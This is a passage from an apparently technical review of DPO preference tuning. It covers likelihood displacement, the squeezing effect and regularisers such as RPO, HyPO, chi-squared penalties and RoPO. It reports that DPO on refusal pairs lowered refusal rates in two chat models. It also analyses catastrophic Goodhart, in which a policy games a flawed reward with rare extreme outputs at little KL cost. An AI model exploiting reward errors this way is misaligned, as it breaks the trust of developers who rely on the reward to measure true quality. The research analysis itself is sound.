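| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it went to answers that contradict the chosen one. Conflicts between training examples cannot explain this, because there was only one example.

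As in the earlier example of overlapping gradients, the cause is shared parameters. A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If training could adjust each logit separately, a small step on one pair would always raise the chosen token's log-probability, in proportion to 1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected). But training can't do this, because each logit is the inner product of a vector for the token and a hidden embedding that summarises the text so far, and all tokens share that embedding.

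DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative an answer is and one for how plain it is, with No at (2, 2), Never at (3, 0) and Yes at (−2, 2). If No is chosen and Never is rejected, the direction is (−1, 2). Adding this to the embedding changes the logit of No by 2, Never by −3 and Yes by 6. Yes gains more than No does because subtracting Never from No removes most of what the two negative answers have in common. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which favours No, but this may not be enough to compensate.

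For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement from a pair before training:

CHES = h_c · h_r − ‖h_c‖²

where h_c and h_r are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and the rejected response. It has the same form as the overlap of gradients in the sigmoid loss section, with embeddings in place of gradients and the sign reversed. The derivation treats the embeddings as freely adjustable, which they are not, so the score needed a test on real models. Razin and colleagues ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen log-probabilities fell furthest in the highest-scoring group and rose in the lowest, and the groups in between followed in order. Edit distance, which measures how far two texts differ in wording, did not predict displacement. Similar wording is therefore a poor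 guide to which pairs cause trouble.

#### The loss of refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They drew two responses per prompt from the model itself and labelled a refusal as better than an answer. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, refusals on the training prompts had become less common:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
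|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The refusal rate fell similarly on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Such a pair resembles the example of preferring "No" over "Never", and training moved probability from refusals to compliance. The refusal rate also fell when the models were trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two answers. When Razin and colleagues instead used responses collected from many different models, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop.

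This is the strongest evidence that displacement can do practical harm, since the models were trained only to refuse, but it comes from two modest-sized models and one benchmark. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction-following that displacement is often benign there, and they do not claim to know where the probability goes in general.

### Pushing down an unlikely response

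*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way a model can leave its reference, called the squeezing effect. It arises when training lowers a token's probability p. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers log p subtracts 1 − p from that token's logit and adds to every other token's logit that other token's probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

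| Token | Before | After a push on D | After a push on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.887 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.0499 | 0.026 | 0.059 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Pushing down token A, which was likely, spreads its probability over the alternatives. Pushing down token D lowers its probability by less than 0.0001, yet A gains almost 0.09, nearly all of it from B and C. If the chosen response has B at that position, B's probability there has fallen by about 40%.

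In DPO, the push up on the chosen response cancels this squeezing wherever the two responses share the same preceding text. After they diverge, only the push down acts at each position of the rejected response, and shared parameters can carry its effect to similar positions in the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland use squeezing to explain why a long DPO run on responses the model didn't generate makes even the desired outputs less likely. They also suggest that their framework explains why fine-tuned models repeat simple phrases. The repetition that Wang and colleagues saw after DPO on InternVL2-8B is consistent with this, though nobody has shown that squeezing caused it.

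*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that take images as well as text, and finds the effect specifically when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one to which the model already gives a low probability. The sigmoid weight does little to prevent the effect at first, because it starts at 0.5 for every pair, however unlikely the rejected response is.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to updates that push down rejected responses, which make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The paper also equates squeezing with likelihood displacement, which goes too far, because displacement still occurs in the single-token experiments, where the chosen and rejected responses share all their preceding text and the squeezing effect cancels.

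The push on rejected responses can be useful as well as harmful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates it from the push on chosen responses and finds that, late in training, the push on rejected responses shapes behaviour on material unlike the training data. This may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

### How much of the fall to expect

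*From r to Q* shows that the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses equals −β times the forward KL, so some fall in the chosen response's probability is normal. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises the conclusion as DPO inevitably lowering that probability. Song and colleagues object that this treats the chosen responses as typical output of the reference model. It is more realistic to assume that the reference model generated both the chosen and rejected responses, which makes the chosen ones better than its average.

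The objection is right, but it makes little difference at the usual values of β. Suppose the true rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation s of 0.5, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy then has a forward KL of s²/(2β²) = 12.5 nats, so the average log-ratio of reference samples is −12.5. With Bradley-Terry labels, the average chosen response has a reward only about 0.11 above the mean, which raises its log-ratio by 1.1 nats. Even the optimal policy therefore lowers the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.4 nats on average, and that of rejected responses by 13.6. Under these assumptions, the log-probability of chosen responses would rise on average only if β were above 1.

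Chosen responses do not inevitably lose probability in real training runs. They gained probability in the low-scoring UltraFeedback groups and on the refusal data from many models. The reference model did not generate those responses, so the identity does not constrain their probabilities.

A developer may even want the probabilities of both responses to fall. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best response is missing from the data, but the policy can infer its quality from features it shares with the other two. The printed rewards make the unseen response the worst of the three, which must be a slip. With the two reward weights swapped, the rewards are 1 and 5.5 for the responses in the data and 10 for the unseen one. At β = 1 and with a uniform reference model, the optimal policy lowers the probability of the better response in the data from 0.33 to 0.011 and raises that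 of the unseen one to 0.989.

A simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features confirmed this. In a second simulation without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. This is puzzling because, if each response has its own logit and the starting policy is uniform, plain gradient descent leaves the unseen logits unchanged and can only lower the probability of unseen responses. The increase probably depends on the starting policy or the optimiser.

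A developer can tell the expected fall from a harmful one by sampling fresh responses from the reference model and comparing their average log-ratio with that of the chosen responses. In the example above, the average is −12.5 for the fresh samples and −11.4 for the chosen responses. If the chosen responses have fallen further than the fresh samples, training on the pairs is lowering their probability beyond the general drift. The comparison works only if the reference model wrote the chosen responses, since text from another source can differ in style and length.

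An unsafe policy can pass this check, because the identity holds for good and bad policies alike. A model whose probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 would satisfy it with a forward KL of at least 3.5 nats, but would now answer "Yes". Determining whether displacement is harmless requires looking at what the policy generates, or counting refusals if the goal is to refuse.

### Whether a small KL is enough

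The policy's behaviour can change greatly even when the reverse KL measured on its samples is small. If we treat the refusal rates as probabilities, the fall from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct requires an average KL of only 0.37 nats per prompt. Song and colleagues also note that a bounded KL allows enormous changes in the probabilities of individual responses. With a KL of 2 nats, a response that the policy produces a tenth of the time can be about e²⁰, or 500 million, times as likely as under the reference model.

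*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in the reward. It treats the measured reward as true quality plus an error, and the answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed over the reference model's responses, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

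A model can leave its reference despite the penalty by producing extreme responses very rarely. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³ under the reference model, and a policy raises it to 1/t while keeping the relative probabilities the same among responses above t and among those below it.

| t | Reference probability | Policy probability | KL (nats) | Gain in measured reward |
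|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 1.5 |

Suppose the reward's error is heavy-tailed, and the policy raises the probability of responses with an error above t to 1/t. As t grows, the gain in expected reward stays the same while the KL from the reference model goes to zero. Raising the probability to 10/t instead would multiply the gain by ten. If the error had an exponential tail, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, raising that probability to 1/t would require a KL of about 1 nat however large t was. When true quality is light-tailed, it can barely change at a KL near zero, so the policy can score far higher than the reference model with almost no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one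 once it becomes a target.

The positive result requires the error X to be light-tailed and independent of true quality V. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/β), where the reward U is V + X, so this factor equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the policy selects for V just as it would if there were no error. If V is light-tailed but unbounded, true quality therefore grows without limit as β falls.

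Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by less than 0.03. A search cannot cover every sequence, so this does not rule out heavy tails. The assumption that errors are independent looks weaker than the assumption that they are light-tailed, because Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation in practice, and light-tailed independent errors would not produce it. Kwa and colleagues also stress that although the low-KL policies exist, training need not find them.

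#### What carries over to DPO

The theorem concerns a fixed reward with an explicit penalty. DPO's implicit reward cannot be heavy-tailed in the same sense. A policy's probabilities sum to 1, so the ratio of policy to reference probability averages at most 1 over the reference model's responses. The reference model therefore produces a response with an implicit reward above t with probability at most exp(−t/β), which is about 1 in 22,000 for β = 0.1 and t = 1. The implicit reward averaged over the policy's own samples is exactly β times the KL, so it can't be large while the KL is small.

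A preference label records only which response won, so an extreme score counts for no more than a narrow win. This limits the effect of any heavy-tailed errors in the scores behind the labels, for example if an AI judge occasionally gives nonsense an extreme score. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻¹² would also almost never appear in a dataset sampled from the reference model. DPO therefore seems less exposed than RLHF to this failure, but it is more exposed to errors on responses that the data never covered, where no label limits the implicit reward.

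### What changes with the BCO pair loss

BCO scores the same responses as the sigmoid loss, so it also fails to directly penalise probability moving to other responses. Fixing the threshold at zero helps a little. In the first coverage example, each scored response wins half its comparisons, so its target log-ratio is zero and an exact fit leaves no probability for the third response. But implicit rewards that are too low by 0.01 would still move 9.5% of the probability to the third response, and a threshold that isn't fixed can fall along with both rewards.

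BCO also fails in the one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues. The comparisons favour the second-best response over the worst, and the policy can make the second-best more probable only by making the best less probable. The bound on large implicit rewards also holds for BCO, because it depends on the policy's probabilities and not on the loss.

Displacement is less certain with BCO, because the theory of Razin and colleagues covers losses that depend on the difference between the two log-probabilities, whereas BCO scores each response separately. Razin and colleagues tested DPO and IPO, and they leave open whether methods such as KTO, which also scores responses separately, behave the same way. BCO starts with the same gradient as the sigmoid loss, so displacement should at least begin in the same way. BCO may be especially unsuitable for pairs of two refusals, because it trains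 the model to classify one of them as a bad response.

A fixed threshold should reduce squeezing later in training. If the chosen reward has fallen to −2.5 and the rejected reward to −3, the sigmoid loss still pushes the rejected response down with a weight of 0.38, while BCO with its threshold fixed at zero uses a weight of only 0.05. If the threshold is instead set at the midpoint of the two rewards, BCO's weight is 0.44, which is higher than the sigmoid loss's.

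## Other ways to hold the model near its reference

A higher β doesn't change which responses the sigmoid loss scores, so it can't stop probability from moving to responses outside the pair. Researchers have tried adding terms to the loss, changing the reference model and restricting how the weights can change. The table applies four of the added terms to the earlier three-response example. Both policies in that example have a sigmoid loss of 0.498, but policy A favours the unlabelled response and policy B favours the chosen one.

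| Added term | Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | −log π(chosen) | 3.00 | 0.12 |
| DPO-Positive | Fall of the chosen log-probability below the reference | 2.30 | 0 |
| Explicit KL | Reverse KL | 2.02 | 0.48 |
| Chi-squared | Half the chi-squared divergence | 4.01 | 0.34 |

All four terms favour policy B. The first two depend only on the chosen response, and the other two depend on the whole distribution.

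### Terms on the chosen response

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives a theoretical justification for the SFT term. Many reward functions can fit the same finite set of pairs. The paper's theoretical algorithm therefore evaluates each policy under a reward that fits the pairs reasonably well but gives that policy a low score relative to a baseline. It then picks the policy with the highest such score, so a policy gains nothing from responses whose high reward the data do not support.

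Under certain conditions, this search reduces to a single loss, which Liu and colleagues call Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO):

RPO loss = sigmoid loss + η · β · E( −log π(y | x) )

The expectation is over responses from the baseline, and η sets the strength of the extra term. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the extra term is the SFT term. If the baseline is the reference model, the extra term equals η · β times the forward KL plus a constant, so it directly penalises drift.

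An example from the paper shows the difference. Three responses a, b and c have reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only label prefers a to b. The sigmoid loss is lowest when b has zero probability, regardless of how the rest is divided between a and c. It therefore permits a policy that gives a and c 0.5 each, even though c is the worst response. The SFT term selects the policy that always produces a. This avoids c, but the policy's reverse KL from the reference is 0.80 nats, only slightly less than the 0.86 of the policy it replaces.

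Liu and colleagues argue that β only scales each pair's gradient, while the SFT term changes its direction. This is true for a single pair, but β also affects the direction of a batch's update by changing how much each pair counts. In their formula β multiplies both parts of the loss, so it doesn't affect the balance between them. With their η of 0.005, the SFT term's push on the chosen response starts at a hundredth of the sigmoid loss's and overtakes it at a reward gap of about 5.3.

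Their theorem bounds how far the tuned policy's average reward can fall below that of any policy the data cover well. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. Unlike the guarantee for DPO, the theorem requires coverage only of the comparison policy. It also assumes that the true reward lies in the family of rewards under consideration. The bound contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 5 and 60,000 pairs, the bound exceeds 50, although no policy can fall short by more than 5. The theorem explains why the term could help, but it can't be used to predict how much protection a real run gets.

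The SFT term adds almost no computation, because the trainer already computes the chosen response's log-probability. Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on two 7B-class chat models and found that the chosen responses kept a notably higher log-probability with RPO. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral-based model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma-based one. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but with 150 prompts each, the standard error is about 4 points. RPO did better in every comparison, but the improvement may be small. The MPO experiments, where the SFT term nearly eliminated unreadable output, are stronger evidence for it.

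#### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues (2024) proposed a more selective term, DPO-Positive, which acts only when the policy gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does. A penalty with this behaviour is

λ · max(0, −log-ratio of chosen)

subtracted from the log-ratio gap inside the sigmoid. For the worked pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −5, the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.403. After both log-ratios fall by 4 nats, the ordinary sigmoid loss is still 0.403, but with λ = 5 the penalised loss is 0.854. The penalty also multiplies the push on the chosen response by 1 + λ relative to the push on the rejected one. In the earlier example of overlapping gradients, any λ above 0.5 is enough to make the chosen response gain probability again.

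DPO-Positive adds negligible computation, but its threshold is questionable. When the reference model generated the pairs, even the optimal policy for the penalised objective can lower the chosen responses' log-probability by several nats on average, so DPO-Positive may resist a decrease needed to reach that optimum. The threshold makes more sense when the chosen responses are known to be correct.

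*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) independently tested DPO-Positive as a baseline and did not show a clear benefit over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO-Positive scored 8.4% against DPO's 9.7% with Mistral 7B, and 7.2% against 8.0% with Llama 2 13B. Llama 3 8B, preference-tuned on mathematics data that Pal and colleagues had prepared, solved 76.9% of a set of school problems with DPO-Positive and 77.3% with DPO. These results provide little evidence about pairs with nearly identical wording, where Pal and colleagues had found that DPO could lower the chosen response's probability.

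### An explicit KL term on fresh samples

The most direct remedy is to put the missing KL term back. Song and colleagues call this Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), and it minimises

sigmoid loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The new coefficient λ is separate from β. At each step the trainer does the following:

1. It computes the sigmoid loss on a batch of preference pairs.
2. It samples new responses from the current policy.
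3. It computes each new response's log-ratio and treats it as a constant.
4. It lowers the log-probability of each new response in proportion to that log-ratio, or raises it if the log-ratio is negative.

Policy A would produce the unlabelled response 95% of the time. That response's log-ratio is 2.25, so the KL term would lower its probability, even though no training pair contains it. In DPO, β does not provide this control.

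The method needs no new labels or reward model, but it requires generating responses during training, which DPO had made unnecessary. The reference model must also stay available to score these responses, so a developer can't save memory by computing all its log-probabilities in advance.

In the previous section's Reddit summary experiments, the KL term raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for the 1.4B model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the 2.8B model. It also cut the KL substantially, but the larger model still drifted by at least 0.9 nats per token. When Song and colleagues extended training to five epochs, HyPO again kept the KL lower than DPO did. Its win rates were still below PPO's.

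They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only the last four layers to save computation. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. This fits the view that less drift preserves more of the model's original abilities, although HyPO still lost 1.1 points on school mathematics problems, compared with 1.3 for DPO.

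HyPO's KL term still has the weaknesses of reverse KL and of sampled estimates described earlier.

### A chi-squared penalty

KL also allows a policy to make a rare response vastly more likely at little cost. Huang and colleagues address this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ ( π(y | x) − π_ref(y | x) )² / π_ref(y | x)

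KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. The table compares the two divergences on the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, where the policy raised the probability of extreme responses from 1/t³ to 1/t.

| t | KL (nats) | Half of χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 500,000 |

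With a chi-squared penalty, this way of gaining reward becomes more expensive as the responses become more extreme.

The new loss follows from the same derivation as DPO's. Suppose the objective subtracts β times the sum of the KL and half the chi-squared divergence. Let z be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. At the optimum, the reward equals β · (z + log z) plus a constant for the prompt, and the constant cancels when the loss compares two responses. The changed loss is therefore

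−log σ( β · (z_c + log z_c) − β · (z_r + log z_r) )

where c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses. DPO has only the logarithms. The extra z makes the implicit reward rise steeply once a response becomes more likely than under the reference model, so a modest increase is enough to satisfy the loss. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can make no response more than 11 times as likely as the reference does. With KL alone, the limit is about 22,000 times.

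The loss also breaks the tie between the two example policies, with 0.494 for policy A and 0.433 for policy B. But the added z approaches zero when a response becomes very unlikely, so after the common fall of 4 nats, the loss for the worked pair is 0.399, almost the same as DPO's 0.403. The added z restrains large increases in probability much more than it restrains likelihood displacement.

One of the bounds in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* limits how far the tuned policy's reward can fall below that of a comparison policy. Apart from terms in a second estimation error, it is

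2ε√C + 2βC + 4ε²/β

Here ε measures the statistical error, and C measures how well the reference model covers the comparison policy. Setting β to 2ε/√C makes the total 8ε√C. DPO's guarantee requires a constant that holds for every policy under consideration, whereas this C concerns only the comparison policy. However, the developer knows neither ε nor C, so they can't use the bound to choose β.

The loss adds little computation because it uses the same log-probabilities as DPO. Its main drawback is that the penalty may be too strict for long responses. An 11-fold increase is only 2.4 nats over the whole response, so a useful β would probably have to be far below DPO's. The ratio z can also become very large when a log-ratio is large, and the gradient grows with it.

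### Changing the reference model

TR-DPO updates the reference model during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who proposed it, report gains over ordinary DPO, but the updates weaken the constraint to stay near the starting checkpoint. Training still limits how far the model moves from a recent policy, but not the total distance it moves. At β = 0.1, a pair with a log-ratio gap of 30 nats has a gradient coefficient of 0.0047. If the trainer then copies the policy into the reference model, the gap returns to zero and the coefficient to 0.05, so training can widen the gap again.

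Results from other groups conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained four Mistral and Llama 3 chat models with both DPO and TR-DPO, and TR-DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 1.4 to 7.5 points higher. In the MPO study, TR-DPO made step-by-step reasoning worse than DPO did.

The learning rate may explain the conflict. The MPO study used a rate five to ten times as high as those Yuan and colleagues tried, and its DPO model's output was already breaking down into repetition. Loosening the anchor to the reference model would plausibly help a policy that had stopped learning too early and harm one that had already moved too far. Measuring the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint would test this explanation, but neither comparison reports it.

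Yuan and colleagues propose a more selective change for pairs where the reference model itself prefers the rejected response. Their method is called Hybrid-DPO and, confusingly, also has the abbreviation HyPO, though it has no KL term and draws no samples. Let m be the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's. DPO's loss depends on the policy's m minus the reference model's m. Hybrid-DPO uses

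policy's m − max(0, reference model's m)

In the worked pair, m is −10 for the reference model and −3 for the policy. DPO uses the difference, an improvement of 7 nats, and gives the pair a weight of 0.33. Hybrid-DPO replaces the −10 with zero, so the difference becomes −3 nats and the weight rises to 0.57, because the policy still ranks the wrong response higher. The two losses are identical on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly.

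Hybrid-DPO needs no more computation than DPO, and their training times differed by about 1%. When only the loss was changed, the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.4% of held-out pairs, up from 55.9% with DPO. Hybrid-DPO's answers also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. The headline gains are larger, with an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 34.7% against DPO's 24.3% for the Llama 3 base model, but that version also uses a stronger reference model and a fixed extra margin of 10 nats. Removing both additions reduced its average advantage over DPO on the Llama 3 models from 8.9 points to 4.7.

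Hybrid-DPO removes the reference model's restraint on the affected pairs, so it should increase drift there. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge another risk, which is that their method pushes the trained model harder towards the wrong answer when a label is wrong and the reference model correctly ranks the other answer higher.

### Penalising the reference model's own response

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, trains the policy away from the reference model by lowering the probability of that model's greedy response, the one it produces by taking the most likely token at every step. The method is abbreviated DPOP, which other papers use for DPO-Positive. The two have nearly opposite purposes, since DPO-Positive keeps the chosen response's probability from falling below its probability under the reference model.

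The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and its weight is the difference between their log-probabilities. For the worked pair that weight is 3. In the best-performing version, the penalty itself depends on the greedy response's average log-probability per token:

−(2/b) · log σ( −b · average log-probability − g )

where b and g are settings separate from β. It falls as the greedy response becomes less likely. The trainer has to generate one extra response per prompt before training and process it alongside each pair.

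On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4% for Llama 3 8B, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Sun chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which probably overstates the gains somewhat. A version that measured the greedy response's probability relative to the reference model reached 43.9% on Llama, and a token-by-token penalty scored slightly below DPO.

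The penalty can help when the greedy response reflects a bad habit that the pairs fail to correct. But it does not depend on whether the response is good, so it penalises good greedy responses too. Sun did not measure drift, and names factuality, reasoning and safety as still needing testing. The method therefore provides evidence that moving away from the reference model can improve chat scores, rather than a way to stay near it.

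### Restricting how the weights move

RoPO, a method from Yang and colleagues, leaves the sigmoid loss unchanged and restricts how training can change the weights. A layer's weight matrix consists of vectors, one for each output neuron, and RoPO splits each vector into a length and a direction. Training can change the lengths, but it can change the directions only by rotating all of them together, so the angles between the vectors stay the same as in the starting model.

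Yang and colleagues chose this restriction because of a measurement called hyperspherical energy, which rises when weight vectors crowd into similar directions. In the layers they examined, supervised fine-tuning lowered the energy and DPO raised it, by more when β was smaller. They suspect that this crowding erases knowledge stored in the angles between the vectors. A rotation can't change the energy, so RoPO prevents the crowding, but that doesn't prove the crowding caused the damage.

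To test forgetting, they first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on eight sets of commonsense questions and then trained it on chat preferences.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Commonsense accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 3.4 | 85.0 |
| DPO | 11.6 | 83.8 |
| DPO-Positive | 9.4 | 81.4 |
| IPO | 7.6 | 85.1 |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4 | 85.0 |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4 |

LoRA, a common technique that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, preserved the model's commonsense accuracy. Much of RoPO's retention may therefore come from training few parameters (0.015% of the total) rather than from preserving angles. RoPO's advantage over LoRA is that it learned the chat task better.

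RoPO also compares well with raising β. With Mistral 7B, standard DPO scored 9.7% on AlpacaEval 2, DPO at β = 0.3 scored 8.1%, and RoPO scored 11.4%. In training runs with Llama 3 8B, RoPO limited the fall in both responses' probabilities about as well as the higher β did, yet ranked pairs as accurately as standard DPO. The restriction adds no computation after training, because the developer can merge the rotation into the weights. It doesn't limit the KL, though, and Yang and colleagues applied it only to two sets of matrices in the attention layers.

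### Use with the BCO pair loss

Wang and colleagues combined the SFT term with the BCO pair loss, both with and without the sigmoid loss. The experiments on RPO, HyPO, Hybrid-DPO, Sun's penalty and RoPO, and Yang and colleagues' test of DPO-Positive, all used the sigmoid loss, so they don't show how these methods would affect BCO.

HyPO's KL term, Sun's penalty and RoPO's rotations don't depend on the form of the preference loss, so a developer could add them to BCO directly. Hybrid-DPO would need a new rule, because it corrects the reference model's ranking of a pair, whereas BCO scores each response separately. The chi-squared reward would fit into BCO's formula, but its unknown constant for each prompt would no longer cancel.

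Moving the reference model would also disturb BCO's threshold, δ. If δ has settled at −0.65 when the trainer copies the policy into the reference model, every implicit reward returns to zero, but δ stays near −0.65 at first because it is a moving average. The weight on chosen responses is then 0.34 and the weight on rejected ones 0.66, so until δ catches up, training pushes rejected responses down almost twice as hard as it pushes chosen ones up. Resetting δ at every update of the reference model would avoid this imbalance.
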